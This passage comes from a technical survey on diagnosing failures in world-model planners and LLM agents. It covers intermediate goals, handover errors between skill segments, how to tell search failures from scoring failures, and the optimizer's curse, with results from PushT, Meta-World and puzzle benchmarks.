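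In the opposite control, Alrasheed and colleagues removed the intermediate goals and gave the planner only the final image and a thirty-step rollout, using the same computation as before. Success rose from 30% to 47%, compared with 76% for nearby expert targets, so the longer rollout accounts for some of the gain. The rest may come from the route the targets provide, from the familiarity of their states, or from five-step predictions being more accurate than thirty-step ones.

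Those expert targets came from a solution to the same episode, which a planner in use would not have. Sakib and colleagues linked recorded frames from many other episodes into a graph, leaving out the test episodes, and had the planner aim for frames a few moves ahead on the shortest path to the goal. They got 85% in the medium maze this way. With a graph built only from random play, the figure was 90%, and with one built from 1% of the training episodes, it was 63%. So in the maze, the benefit doesn't depend on having the answer to the test episode or on expert behaviour.

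Where the targets come from matters more on PushT. With targets three moves ahead and goals 150 steps away, the planner succeeded 30% of the time when the path could jump freely between recordings, and 72% when a penalty on jumps kept the path on continuous recorded pushes. A frame from another recording can be close in latent space but still be unreachable, because it shows the block in a position that no short push would produce.

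Another result from Sakib and colleagues shows how much of the solution a route of intermediate goals can reveal. On six Meta-World tasks that involve moving an object, they used the simulator as the predictor and kept the usual latent distance. The planner solved none of 72 episodes when its goal was the final image, but 65 when its goal was a frame twenty steps ahead in the episode's own demonstration. They explain that the robot arm dominates the latent distance, and that copying the recorded arm positions moves the object as a side effect. The planner may therefore have succeeded by following the arm, without being any better at determining where the object should go.

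Running the planner with an untrained predictor tests whether the intermediate targets are enough for success on their own. Alrasheed and colleagues ran this control in an earlier comparison, with three encoders on four tasks. With targets five steps ahead, the success rate was 76% for trained predictors and 0.8% for a randomly initialised one. A high success rate for the untrained predictor would have meant that almost any actions could get the planner from one target to the next. The swapped-goal control that Zhang and Li used for ranking is also worth adding. Success should collapse when the intermediate goals come from an unrelated episode.

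If a trained policy proposes the candidates, the policy on its own has to be the baseline. In *PILOT* (2026), a planner given only the final goal solved none of the episodes on ten long robot tasks. Expert intermediate goals and proposals from a policy together brought it to 88%, but the policy alone already solved 38%. (With goals from a video generator in place of the expert's, the figure was 60%.)

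The effect of familiar states is the hardest to isolate. One control starts the agent in a familiar state, partway along the known solution, and gives it only the final goal. If success is high from later states and falls steadily for earlier ones, distance to the goal is the more likely cause of failure. If success is low even from a state just short of the goal, the last part of the route is itself hard.

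Another control is to move the agent off course mid-episode. When Sakib and colleagues did this, success with nearby targets fell from 86% to 65% in the maze and from 93% to 74% in TwoRoom. This mainly tests recovery, because the displaced ball is still in a familiar maze. It would be more direct to log how far each visited latent state lies from its nearest neighbour in the training data, with and without intermediate goals.

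### Policies that ignore nearby goals

Nearby goals can also fail to help a goal-conditioned policy because of the goals it saw in training. Such a policy maps the current state and a goal straight to an action, without any search. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) tested these policies with an ideal planner that always supplied an optimal intermediate goal at a fixed distance. This let them separately vary how far ahead the training goals lay, how far ahead the planner's intermediate goals lay, and how far away the final goal was.

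They kept the last two fixed and trained policies on increasingly distant goals, each taken from later in the same recording. On four OGBench tasks with several objects, policies that imitate recorded actions became much worse at reaching even nearby targets. Policies trained by reinforcement learning declined less, and how much less depended on the training objective.

Their explanation is that a distant goal says little about the next action. Let $I_k=I(A_t;S_{t+k}\mid S_t)$ be the information that the state $k$ steps ahead carries about the current action, given the current state. The action affects the distant future only through the nearer future, so for any $k'>k$

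$$I_{k'}\le I_k .$$

A distant goal state gives no more information about the next action than a nearer one, and may give less. The loss is the information the nearer state would add about the action if the distant state were already known. Suppose an arm has to move three cubes and the recordings contain all six orders equally often. A picture of the scene a few steps later shows which cube the arm is approaching, but a picture of the finished arrangement leaves all three cubes equally likely. A network trained mostly on pictures of finished arrangements gains little from using the goal, and may still ignore it when the goal is only a few steps away.

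Further experiments support this account. When the team replaced some training goals with unrelated states, which weakens the link between goal and action without making the goals more distant, every type of policy got worse. The team also measured how strongly the chosen action responds to small changes in the goal and in the current state. Training with more distant goals reduced the goal's share of this response at every test distance. Training policies to copy how a short-range policy responds to the current state raised success from 4% to 30% with three cubes and from 40% to 57% with two.

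A planner like DINO-WM is less exposed to this problem because it compares every predicted outcome with the goal explicitly. But if a trained policy proposes the candidates or carries out the plan, a lack of improvement with nearby goals doesn't necessarily mean the predictor is at fault. A quick check is to hold the state fixed, change the goal and see whether the policy's action changes.

### Adding up the segments

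Intermediate goals divide a task into segments, and an engineer can measure each one separately by resetting the agent to the state where that segment begins. At each reset, *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark built around robot failures, checks that the restored simulator state exactly matches the saved one, clears stored observations, and empties the queue of planned actions. It repeats each start with the same three random seeds for every system. A planner that begins each search from its previous plan also needs to discard that plan at each reset.

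Suppose a route has five segments and each succeeds 95% of the time from a reset. If failures are independent and nothing changes when the segments follow one another, the whole route should succeed in

$$0.95^5\approx 0.774$$

of runs, or 77%. Now suppose the planner completes only 60% when it runs the segments in sequence. One explanation is errors at the handovers: a segment passes its arrival test but leaves the agent in a state from which the next segment often fails. The ball may arrive too fast, or the gripper may hold the object at an awkward angle.

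The other explanation is that the segments differ in difficulty and the 95% is too high for the ones in these episodes, perhaps because the engineer measured mostly easy ones. If the five segments did average 95%, their failure rates would add up to 25%, so total success could not drop below 75%, however much the segments differed and whether or not the failures were independent.

The gap between the predicted 77% and the measured 60% could also be due to chance, because small errors in the segment success rates compound. If each of the five segments succeeded 90% of the time, the predicted rate would be 59%. The standard error of the 77% prediction is about 9 points with 20 trials per segment and about 4 points with 100. The measured 60% also has a standard error of about 7 points if it comes from 50 runs.

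Counting how many runs enter and finish each segment shows where the loss occurs. In this invented example, 100 runs produce the 60%.

| Segment | Success from a reset | Runs that entered | Runs that finished | Success in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| 2 | 95% | 95 | 90 | 95% |
| 3 | 95% | 90 | 67 | 74% |
| 4 | 95% | 67 | 63 | 94% |
| 5 | 95% | 63 | 60 | 95% |

Nearly all the extra failures happen in the third segment. To test whether the handovers cause them, the engineer can rerun the sequence and, after each arrival, reset the agent to the recorded state before giving it the next target. If success rises to about 77%, the handovers caused the loss. If it stays near 60%, the third segment is harder in these episodes than in the separate tests.

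Robotics researchers have seen handover errors for years. *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (2021) describes a chair-assembly task in which a baseline learned the first three subtasks but not the last, because the third left the robot in too wide a range of states. Restricting the states in which each skill ends made the next one easier to learn. *Long-VLA* (2025) found that subtasks on CALVIN, a robot benchmark, succeeded less often when run in sequence than when run separately. In *DexArena* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, policies that could do the separate stages often failed at the full task when nobody reset the scene between stages.

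*Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. The household robot in the paper has one trained policy for each group of related skills. Starting from saved simulator states, the robot picked up an object in 28 of 29 attempts, moved to a place in 27 of 35 and set an object down on a surface in all six. In full tasks, where each skill starts from wherever the last one stopped, it completed on average 19.5% of the planned steps and almost never finished a task.

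Some of this comes from failures compounding across steps. Even with perfect handovers, a twelve-step plan that alternates between moving (77% success) and picking up (97%) would succeed only about 17% of the time. The team also judged success differently in the two settings. The logs give stronger evidence of a handover problem. Skills that work from saved states often run out of time before reaching a state from which the next skill could start. Resetting the robot at each boundary between skills would show how much the handovers lower the success rate, but the setup for full tasks could not restore arbitrary states.

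## Telling bad intermediate goals from bad execution

A planner that sets its own intermediate goals can fail by choosing a goal that is unreachable or unhelpful, or by choosing a good goal and not reaching it. In both cases the agent misses the final goal, so the success rate doesn't distinguish the two failures.

An engineer can tell bad intermediate goals from bad execution by running the planner twice on the same episodes, with the lower level unchanged. In the first run, the intermediate goals come from a known solution, with the spacing and controls described above. In the second, the upper level generates them. Failures in the first run are execution failures, and the drop in success from the first run to the second is due to bad goals. A third run with only the final goal shows whether the upper level helps.

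### The split on PushT

Caselli and colleagues ran this comparison on their two-level version of LeWorldModel. They froze the original model and trained only the upper level, whose macro-actions are vectors of 32 numbers. The table gives PushT success rates in percent, averaged over three seeds of 50 episodes each.

| Planner | Goal 25 steps away | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel alone (flat) | 94.0 | 52.7 | 18.0 |
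| two-level, generated goals | 89.3 | 38.7 | 15.3 |
| two-level, true future states as goals | not run | 73.3 | not run |

At 50 steps, the upper level lowered success by 14 points, even though the two-level planner searched more. Its lower level alone scored 900 candidates per round, compared with 300 for the flat planner.

The lower level succeeded in 73.3% of episodes when its goals were true future states from the recording, so using generated goals lowered the success rate by about 35 percentage points. The standard deviations across seeds were 9.0 points with generated goals and 4.2 with true ones, so a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

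The remaining 27% of episodes failed even with correct goals, so an upper level that reproduced the recorded states perfectly would not fix them. Some of these failures may come from the spacing of the goals, but the rest come from the lower level's predictions, planning cost or search.

### How the search exploited its final cost

Caselli and colleagues then examined the upper level without executing its plans. For a plan of two macro-actions $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, the upper predictor $p_{\mathrm{hi}}$ and the planning cost are

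$$\hat z_1=p_{\mathrm{hi}}(z_0,\ell_1),\qquad \hat z_2=p_{\mathrm{hi}}(\hat z_1,\ell_2),\qquad C=\lVert \hat z_2-z_g\rVert^2 .$$

The lower planner receives $\hat z_1$ as its target, but the cost depends directly only on $\hat z_2$. A useless first target therefore does not raise the cost, as long as some second macro-action brings the final prediction close to the goal.

The next table gives the mean squared error of each prediction. In the first row, each prediction starts from the true latent state. In the other two rows, the second prediction starts from the first, as it does in the planner.

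| Macro-actions | Starting point of second prediction | First-stage error | Second-stage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true state | 0.081 | 0.104 |
| true | first prediction | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| chosen by search | first prediction | 0.347 | 0.011 |

With true macro-actions, the error grows from the first stage to the second, as expected when predictions build on each other. With searched macro-actions, the first-stage error is four times as large and the second-stage error is the lowest in the table.

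The search reached 0.011 by finding inputs for which the predictor's output is almost exactly at the goal, whether or not the real outcome would be. This doesn't mean the predictor has become more accurate. Its error is 0.104 even with the true state and the true macro-action, which is too large to establish that a plan will end within 0.011 of the goal.

Such inputs exist because the predictor trained only on macro-actions that came from real action sequences. These fill only part of the 32-dimensional space, but CEM can sample anywhere in it, including vectors that match no real actions. The predictor's output for those vectors may be wrong.

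A large first-stage error could also be harmless, since a plan may differ from the recorded route and be just as good. Two other results make this unlikely here. The lower planner did far worse with the generated targets than with the true ones. The generated targets also looked blurred when Caselli and colleagues decoded the latent states into pictures, although the same decoder gave sharp pictures of predictions made from true macro-actions.

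### Keeping the search near real actions

Caselli and colleagues fixed this by restricting the upper search. They encoded stretches of action from the training data into a bank of macro-action sequences. Each candidate is now a sequence from the bank plus a small change, and CEM adjusts only the changes.

They also tried staged execution, in which the upper level plans once at the start and the lower level pursues the stored targets in order, each for a fixed time. Normally the upper level replans during the episode. The table compares the four combinations with all other settings equal.

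| Upper search | Upper-level plan | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| unrestricted | replanned | 35.3 | 15.3 |
| restricted | replanned | 34.7 | 32.7 |
| unrestricted | staged | 42.0 | 15.3 |
| restricted | staged | 64.0 | 22.0 |

At 50 steps, restricting the search made no real difference with replanning in these settings, but it raised staged success to 64.0%, 11 points above the flat planner and nine below the result with true goals. The restriction also raised the success of a replanning planner that used a single macro-action from 38.7% to 48.7%, still below the flat planner. At 75 steps, replanning did better than staged execution, probably because errors in a longer stored plan go uncorrected. Replanning reached 32.7%, against 18.0% for the flat planner.

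At 25 steps, the restriction lowered staged success from 90.7% to 70.7%, so the repair needs a different way of executing the plan at each distance. Caselli and colleagues chose the best settings from the same results they report, which probably makes 64.0% a little too high. The flat planner also searched less, although You and colleagues found that extra candidates did little for LeWorldModel on distant goals. Nobody ran the true-goal test at 75 steps, so it is unclear which level causes most of the remaining failures there.

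### Measuring the error of a generated goal

Generated goals can also be compared directly with the states that a demonstration reached. But a raw latent distance is hard to interpret, because a network that repeats the current state will have a small error if little changes from one goal to the next.

Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026), in *FF-JEPA*, divide by the error of doing exactly that. Their planner has no upper-level search. A network trained on demonstration videos proposes the next three intermediate goals, and a frozen world model plans towards the nearest one. If $\hat g_k$ is the $k$-th proposed goal and $\Delta$ the spacing between goals, the relative error is

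$$e_k=\frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert \hat g_k-z_{t+k\Delta}\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert z_t-z_{t+k\Delta}\rVert^2}.$$

A value of 0 means a perfect prediction, and 1 means the network does no better than copying the current frame. Masip and colleagues average the three values over 512 stretches of held-out demonstrations.

On LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, two goal networks were tested with the same DINO-WM world model. The network that outputs a single best guess had an error of 0.55, and the planner succeeded in 81.5% of episodes. The network that samples from a range of possible goals had an error of 0.82, and the planner succeeded in 10.8%. Because the world model was the same, the difference in success probably comes from the goals.

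In Masip and colleagues' full results, the sampling network had the larger error in all twelve combinations of world model and task set, but the lower success in only seven. These results do not support their general conclusion that, for a given world model, the goal network with the larger error plans worse.

One reason is that squared error favours an average. Suppose a robot stands at 0, and half the demonstrations go next to $-1$ and half to $+1$. A network that predicts the average, 0, has a relative error of 1. A network that samples $-1$ and $+1$ equally often is exactly right half the time and has a squared error of 4 the other half, so its relative error is 2. The sampling network has the higher error even though both of its goals are real next steps and the average would leave the robot where it is.

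Held-out demonstrations also leave out the situations in which a planner has difficulty. In Basement, a simulated four-legged robot walks through a building, and the demonstrations contain no collisions. When the robot got stuck against a wall, the best-guess network kept proposing the same goal, and the robot freed itself in 46.5% of these runs, compared with 77.5% with the sampling network. On PushT, the pusher left the picture in 29% of episodes, but the proposed goals still showed it beside the block. These results are a reason to inspect goals from states the planner visits, as well as from demonstrations.

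A low error doesn't guarantee success either. The lowest error in the study, 0.03, came from a Basement world model trained with SIGReg, the method LeWorldModel uses to keep latent states spread out. With that model, the planner succeeded in only 38.7% of episodes. The error depends on each model's latent space, so it isn't very useful for comparing world models. A planner that picks goals with a trained value function can also choose badly because that function is noisy, even if every proposed goal is realistic.

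Another test keeps the generated goals and changes the execution. On LIBERO-Goal, Masip and colleagues started CEM from a learned distribution of plausible actions instead of a standard Gaussian. With the same goal network, success rose from 67.8% to 89.0%, so the goals were good enough in many episodes where the original search had failed. Without goals or search, the learned distribution succeeded in only 3.8% of episodes.

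### Supplying a correct plan to a language model

When a language model plans in text, giving the system a correct plan is equivalent to giving it a correct intermediate goal. If it still fails, execution is at fault. *Alpha* (2026) tested this in a robot arm system by replacing the language model with a scripted planner. In 60 matched episodes, some with deliberate disturbances to the robot or its sensors, both planners succeeded in the same 33 and failed in the other 27, so the scripted plans prevented none of the language model's failures.

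In another 15 episodes that corrupted the planner's output, the scripted planner always succeeded and the language model never did. *Alpha* concludes that the language model has no reasoning deficit under physical disturbances. That conclusion is too strong, because tasks that a script can plan are not a demanding test of planning.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed planning from the task. They gave models a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for Qwen3-32B, the best in this test, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

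If every step succeeds with the same probability $p$, the number of steps at which success falls to one half is

$$H_{0.5}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

At a constant 99% accuracy per step, overall accuracy would fall to one half after about 69 steps. Reaching one half after 15 turns corresponds to an average of about 95.5%, though accuracy fell as the run went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. With a fully correct history, the largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100, so the length of the conversation was not the main problem. Accuracy at that turn fell as the researchers put more wrong answers into the history. Like resetting a robot at the start of each segment, this method separates the difficulty of a step from the damage done by earlier steps.

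Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models complete much longer tasks within a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. These are 2025 models, and adding numbers is far simpler than most work that agents do.

### The dispute over puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, ran a better-known test with supplied algorithms. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of $N$ disks takes at least $2^N-1$ moves. The reasoning models they tested solved small stacks and failed on large ones. The models still failed at about the same size when the prompt included a correct recursive algorithm. The same happened in Checker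 Jumping, where two rows of pieces have to swap places.

The Hanoi result is good evidence of an execution problem. Checker Jumping is a weaker test because its algorithm tries every legal move and backs up from dead ends, so the model still had to search for a solution.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that much of the apparent collapse came from the test design. Models sometimes stop listing moves to keep an answer short, and the scoring counts this as failure. In a third puzzle, River Crossing, the versions with six or more pairs of people and a three-person boat have no solution.

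Lawsen was right about River Crossing, and Shojaee and colleagues later restricted that puzzle to fewer than six pairs, but it was not part of the supplied-algorithm test. Output length also doesn't fully explain the failures. By Lawsen's own estimate, the limit of 64,000 tokens (word fragments) leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, while most models failed before nine. With eight disks, Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, whereas a model that only stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list.

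Lawsen also asked models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. Here the model supplies the method and a computer carries it out, the reverse of the supplied-algorithm test. Together, the two results suggest that the models knew how to solve Tower of Hanoi but could not reliably write out hundreds of moves.

### Small slips and hard steps

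Execution errors can be spread across many moves or concentrated in a few, and the two patterns need different repairs. An average error rate of 1% over 195 moves gives a 14% chance of a flawless run if the errors are spread evenly, but no chance if they all come from two moves that always go wrong. An engineer should therefore record the error rate at each move as well as the average.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supplied a simple rule for choosing which disk to move at each step of Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy still collapsed on long sequences, and its decline matched an accumulation of small random errors.

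In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a different pattern in Checkers Jumping, another name for Checker Jumping. They supplied the optimal strategy, so the models didn't need to search, and asked for each move in a separate call that contained only the current board. With at least 12 pieces on each side, o4-mini was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. GPT-5.2 had such hard moves with 15 pieces on each side.

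Voting among repeated answers corrects random slips, but not a mistake the model makes consistently. With 11 pieces per side, voting raised o4-mini's success rate from 14% to 76%, but with 13 the model still solved no runs. Pushkin and Abbé then had the model work out eight moves at a time whenever its answers disagreed, and combined predictions from neighbouring positions. Together, these changes solved 76% of runs with 13 pieces.

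The software around a model can also cause execution failures. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard checksum, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to pass the right numbers from one call to the next. On one provider, 21 of 34 completed runs were correct, while another 71 runs gave no answer, including some that the researchers had aborted. When the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, the success rate fell sharply, although the model, instructions and input were the same.

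Pai and Xian also separated new errors from the consequences of earlier ones. They put the model's first wrong value into a correct implementation and used that implementation to finish the calculation. If the result matches the model's final answer, that single error explains the failure.

Newer models still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for working 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step tasks in one set was about a fifth of its score on short ones. The decline was smaller when the model worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The benchmark does not supply a plan, so the decline could come from planning, execution or both.

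Open-ended work may have no correct plan to supply, but an engineer can still keep the model's own plans and improve their execution. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that agents using a general-purpose loop followed the structure of their declared plan in only 22–45% of runs. Programs that enforced the structure raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, they raised it only from 36% to 44%, so most failures there have another cause, such as a poor plan or a step the agent cannot do.

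## Telling search failures from scoring failures

A planner such as DINO-WM ranks an explicit list of candidates, so an engineer can score a correct plan with the planner's own cost function and compare it with the candidates the planner tried. If the correct plan has the lowest cost, the planner would have chosen it, but the search never proposed it. If a failing candidate has a lower cost, the planner would not have chosen the correct plan even if the search had proposed it.

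The distinction between search and scoring failures comes from machine translation, where a program searches for the translation that a trained model scores highest. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, separates search errors, where the program misses the highest-scoring translation, from model errors, where the model gives a worse translation a higher score. Search errors can hide model errors. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used an exact search, which always finds the highest-scoring translation, and found that this translation was often empty. Wider searches make fewer search errors but also lower translation quality, and Stahlberg and Byrne linked the two.

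### The known-solution test

Jia and colleagues apply the same comparison to planners, in four steps.

1. Take an episode the planner failed and an action sequence that solves it. Execute the sequence from the same start to confirm that it works.
2. Collect the costs of all the candidates the planner scored during the failed run.
3. Score the known solution with the same cost function, using the outcome the model predicts for it.
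4. Compare this cost with that of the cheapest candidate.

Let $\bar a$ be the known solution, $\mathcal C$ the set of candidates and $c$ the planning cost. In symbols, the search is to blame when

$$\min_{a\in\mathcal C}c(a)>c(\bar a),$$

and the scoring is to blame in all other cases. In the PushT episode with a known solution at 0.091 and a cheapest recorded candidate at 0.33, the search was at fault.

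The test needs the cost of the picture the model predicts for the known solution, because the planner would have used that cost. The easiest mistake is to score the picture the solution really produces. That picture is the goal itself, so its cost would be zero and almost every failure would look like a search failure. Rescoring a few stored candidates with the same code and checking that their costs don't change guards against other mismatches.

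For PushT, Jia and colleagues took their known solutions from 30-step stretches of recorded demonstrations. They replayed each stretch in the simulator and used its last frame as the goal, so the recorded actions are guaranteed to solve the task. For Wall, where the environment sets goals at random, they scripted a path through the door.

The solution also has to fit within one plan. In the standard Meta-World protocol, the goal is 100 steps away, but a plan covers only 30. The expert's first 30 actions did not have a lower cost than CEM's candidates in any of 44 failures, but those actions stop short of the goal, so the comparison is a poor test of the cost function. Alrasheed and colleagues found that planning for targets beyond the rollout fails even with the simulator as predictor. Jia and colleagues therefore built shorter Meta-World tasks, with goals 30 steps away.

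### Missed solutions on PushT and Wall

DINO-WM failed 20 of 64 PushT tasks, where success required both the block and the pusher to end in place. In 17 of the 20 failures, the known solution scored better than all 900 recorded candidates.

To check these labels, Jia and colleagues executed the 900 candidates, which came from the first, fifteenth and last CEM rounds of each task. Only three of the 20 failures had a successful candidate, the same three that the test had labelled scoring failures. In the other 17, better ranking could not have helped because none of the recorded candidates succeeded. The team also trained 20 new rankers on the executed outcomes, and none outperformed the original cost. But when they added 100 slightly altered copies of the known solution to the candidates, the original cost selected a successful plan in 63 of the 64 tasks, up from 44. This control requires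 knowing the solution, so it can't serve as a fix, but it confirms that the cost could identify good plans.

The pattern held on 96 evaluation episodes whose recordings neither model had trained on. The search was at fault in 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures and in 23 of JEPA-WM's 28. On Wall, it was at fault in 19 of 25 failures. The agent often stayed in the starting room, even though the scripted path through the door had a lower cost than any candidate in CEM's last round.

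### Overrated plans on Meta-World

The shorter Meta-World tasks gave the opposite result. DINO-WM failed 67 of 112 and JEPA-WM failed 85, and every one was a scoring failure.

A scoring failure can come from the predictor or from the latent distance. To find out which, Jia and colleagues, like Zhang and Li, applied the planning cost to the images that the executed plans produced. This *real-outcome cost* differs from the *predicted cost* only because of the predictor's errors. The table gives medians for DINO-WM over the 112 tasks.

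| Plan | Tasks solved | Predicted cost | Real-outcome cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM's cheapest candidate | 44 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| demonstration that the model ranks first | 78 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| demonstration with the most similar start and end | 72 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| known solution | 112 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

CEM's choice had a lower predicted cost than the known solution but a much worse outcome. In all 68 tasks where the lowest-cost candidate failed, its real-outcome cost was higher than predicted, typically by a factor of 2.3. In the door-opening episode, the plan that left the door half open had a predicted cost of 0.79, compared with 1.00 for the known solution, but its real-outcome cost was 1.67.

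Jia and colleagues measure how well a cost separates successes from failures with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen successful plan has a lower cost than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two successful plans have costs of 0.2 and 0.5, and two failed plans have costs of 0.4 and 0.9. The successful plan has the lower cost in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC is 1 if every successful plan has a lower cost than every failed one, and 0.5 if the cost is uninformative.

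On Meta-World, the latent distance separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when computed from the real outcome, but only 0.54 when computed from the predicted outcome. The predictor's errors removed almost all of the distance's ability to distinguish the two.

These figures mix plans from different tasks. When a successful and a failed plan for the same task were compared, the successful one had the lower real-outcome cost in 98% of pairs but the lower predicted cost in only 25%. The comparison included plans that CEM had picked for their low predicted cost, so its failed plans were bound to have low predicted costs. The 25% figure therefore doesn't mean that the predictions were worse than chance in general.

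Zhang and Li saw much less improvement in normalised regret than Jia and colleagues when they scored real outcomes on their own Meta-World task. The tasks may explain the difference, since none of the candidates from Zhang and Li's planner's own search reached the goal, whereas Jia and colleagues chose goals that a single plan can reach.

Jia and colleagues also tested two models, both trained on recordings of real robots, in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. All 25 failures were scoring failures. However, an arm that stayed still solved 69 of the 90 tasks, so the result is mainly evidence about small reaching movements.

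### Why the cheapest candidate is often overrated

The predicted cost of a candidate is its real-outcome cost plus an error:

$$c(a)=c_{\mathrm{real}}(a)+\epsilon(a).$$

A candidate can have a low predicted cost because it is good or because the prediction is far too low. Choosing the lowest prediction among many candidates favours both, so the chosen candidate's true cost tends to be higher than predicted. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

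Suppose every candidate plan has a real-outcome cost of 1, and the errors in predicted cost are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest predicted cost will average about 0.85 among ten candidates and about 0.68 among a thousand, even though the real cost is 1 in both cases. A better plan with a real cost of 0.8 and no prediction error would usually beat the lowest prediction among ten candidates but lose to the lowest among a thousand.

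In general, if $N$ candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chosen one looks better than it is by an amount that grows roughly as

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

When candidates differ in quality, Jia and colleagues bound the loss from choosing by predicted cost. If $\hat a$ is the cheapest candidate by prediction, then

$$\mathbb E\,c_{\mathrm{real}}(\hat a)-\min_a c_{\mathrm{real}}(a)\le 2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

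With a small $\sigma$, the planner chooses a candidate close to the best it has, so if it fails, it had no good candidate. With a large $\sigma$, the bound allows a bad choice even when a good candidate is available.

Only errors that differ between candidates affect their ranking. If the predictor makes every outcome look 0.2 worse, the ranking stays the same. On Meta-World, about half of the squared error was shared by all the demonstrations compared within a task. A predictor's average error is therefore a poor guide to how well it ranks candidates.

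The same reasoning shows what a scoring failure proves. Suppose the known solution has a real-outcome cost of 0 and every candidate has one of at least $\Delta$. If some candidate $a$ nevertheless has a predicted cost no higher than the known solution's, then

$$\epsilon(\bar a)=c(\bar a)\ge c(a)\ge \Delta+\epsilon(a),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \epsilon(\bar a)-\epsilon(a)\ge\Delta .$$

The model's errors in estimating the costs of the two plans differ by at least the gap in quality between the plans. On Meta-World, the model typically overestimated the cost of the known solution by 0.58 and underestimated the cost of CEM's lowest-cost candidate by 0.29.

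Both results on the size of the overrating assume that the set of candidates is fixed and that prediction errors are unrelated to candidate quality. CEM satisfies neither condition, because each round samples near the candidates with the lowest predicted cost, and prediction errors tend to grow away from the training data. Jia and colleagues therefore use the error model to generate predictions to test.

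### A search four times as large

If the search is at fault and a larger search finds a plan with a lower predicted cost, that plan should also have a better real outcome. If the scores are at fault, the larger search should mainly find plans that the model overrates more.

Jia and colleagues raised the number of candidates per round from 300 to 1,200. For each task, they recorded how much the predicted cost and the real-outcome cost of the lowest-cost final candidate changed, and computed the rank correlation between the two changes. They had predicted that the correlation would be above 0.2 on PushT and below 0.2 on Meta-World.

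| Task | Model | Correlation of the changes | Solved, normal search | Solved, larger search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (96) | DINO-WM | 0.51 | 62 | 70 |
| PushT (96) | JEPA-WM | 0.24 | 68 | 70 |
| Meta-World (112) | DINO-WM | −0.10 | 45 | 43 |
| Meta-World (112) | JEPA-WM | −0.02 | 27 | 34 |

All four predictions held. On Meta-World, the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks for each model, but DINO-WM's median real-outcome cost rose from 0.63 to 0.67. The evidence is weaker for JEPA-WM. Its seven extra successes on Meta-World ($p=0.21$) and the difference between the two environments could both be due to chance.

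The labels were less useful for predicting which individual PushT failures the larger search would repair. It repaired search failures and scoring failures at almost the same rate (16 of 52 and three of ten). A search failure means that the planner would have picked the known solution if it had been among the samples, but four times as many samples may still miss it.

Searching less did not fix the scoring failures either. On 28 further Meta-World tasks, DINO-WM solved 13 with the normal 300 candidates per round and 9 with 30. None of the failures became a search failure, so even 450 evaluations were enough to find a plan that scored better than the known solution.

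A larger CEM run changes where the planner samples as well as how many candidates it considers, so Jia and colleagues ran a separate test that varied only the number of candidates. They executed 30 retrieved demonstrations for each of 168 Meta-World tasks, then used DINO-WM to choose from random subsets of different sizes. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Demonstrations to choose from | At least one succeeds | Chosen by real-outcome cost | Chosen by predicted cost |
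|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 77 | 68 | 54 |
| 30 | 95 | 80 | 50 |

Having more choices helped a lot when the cost used real outcomes but hardly at all when it used predictions. On the third of tasks where the model was worst at ranking candidates, increasing the number of demonstrations from one to 30 lowered success from 42% to 32%. On PushT, however, the model's choice among all 900 recorded candidates solved 69% of tasks, close to the 73% that at least one candidate solved.

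### Making the predictor less precise

PushT and Wall had mostly search failures, and Meta-World and RoboCasa had only scoring failures, so the labels might just reflect the type of environment. Jia and colleagues tested this by damaging the model, rounding the weights in the predictor's linear layers to fewer bits, as engineers do to make networks run faster. They kept the encoder, cost function, search and PushT tasks the same. The table shows the number of scoring failures out of all failures on 32 tasks (31 for JEPA-WM at full precision).

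| Predictor's precision | DINO-WM | JEPA-WM |
|---|---|---|
| full | 2 of 9 | 2 of 6 |
| 6 bits | 12 of 15 | 0 of 3 |
| 5 bits | 19 of 21 | 3 of 8 |
| 4 bits | 29 of 32 | 8 of 11 |
| 3 bits | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

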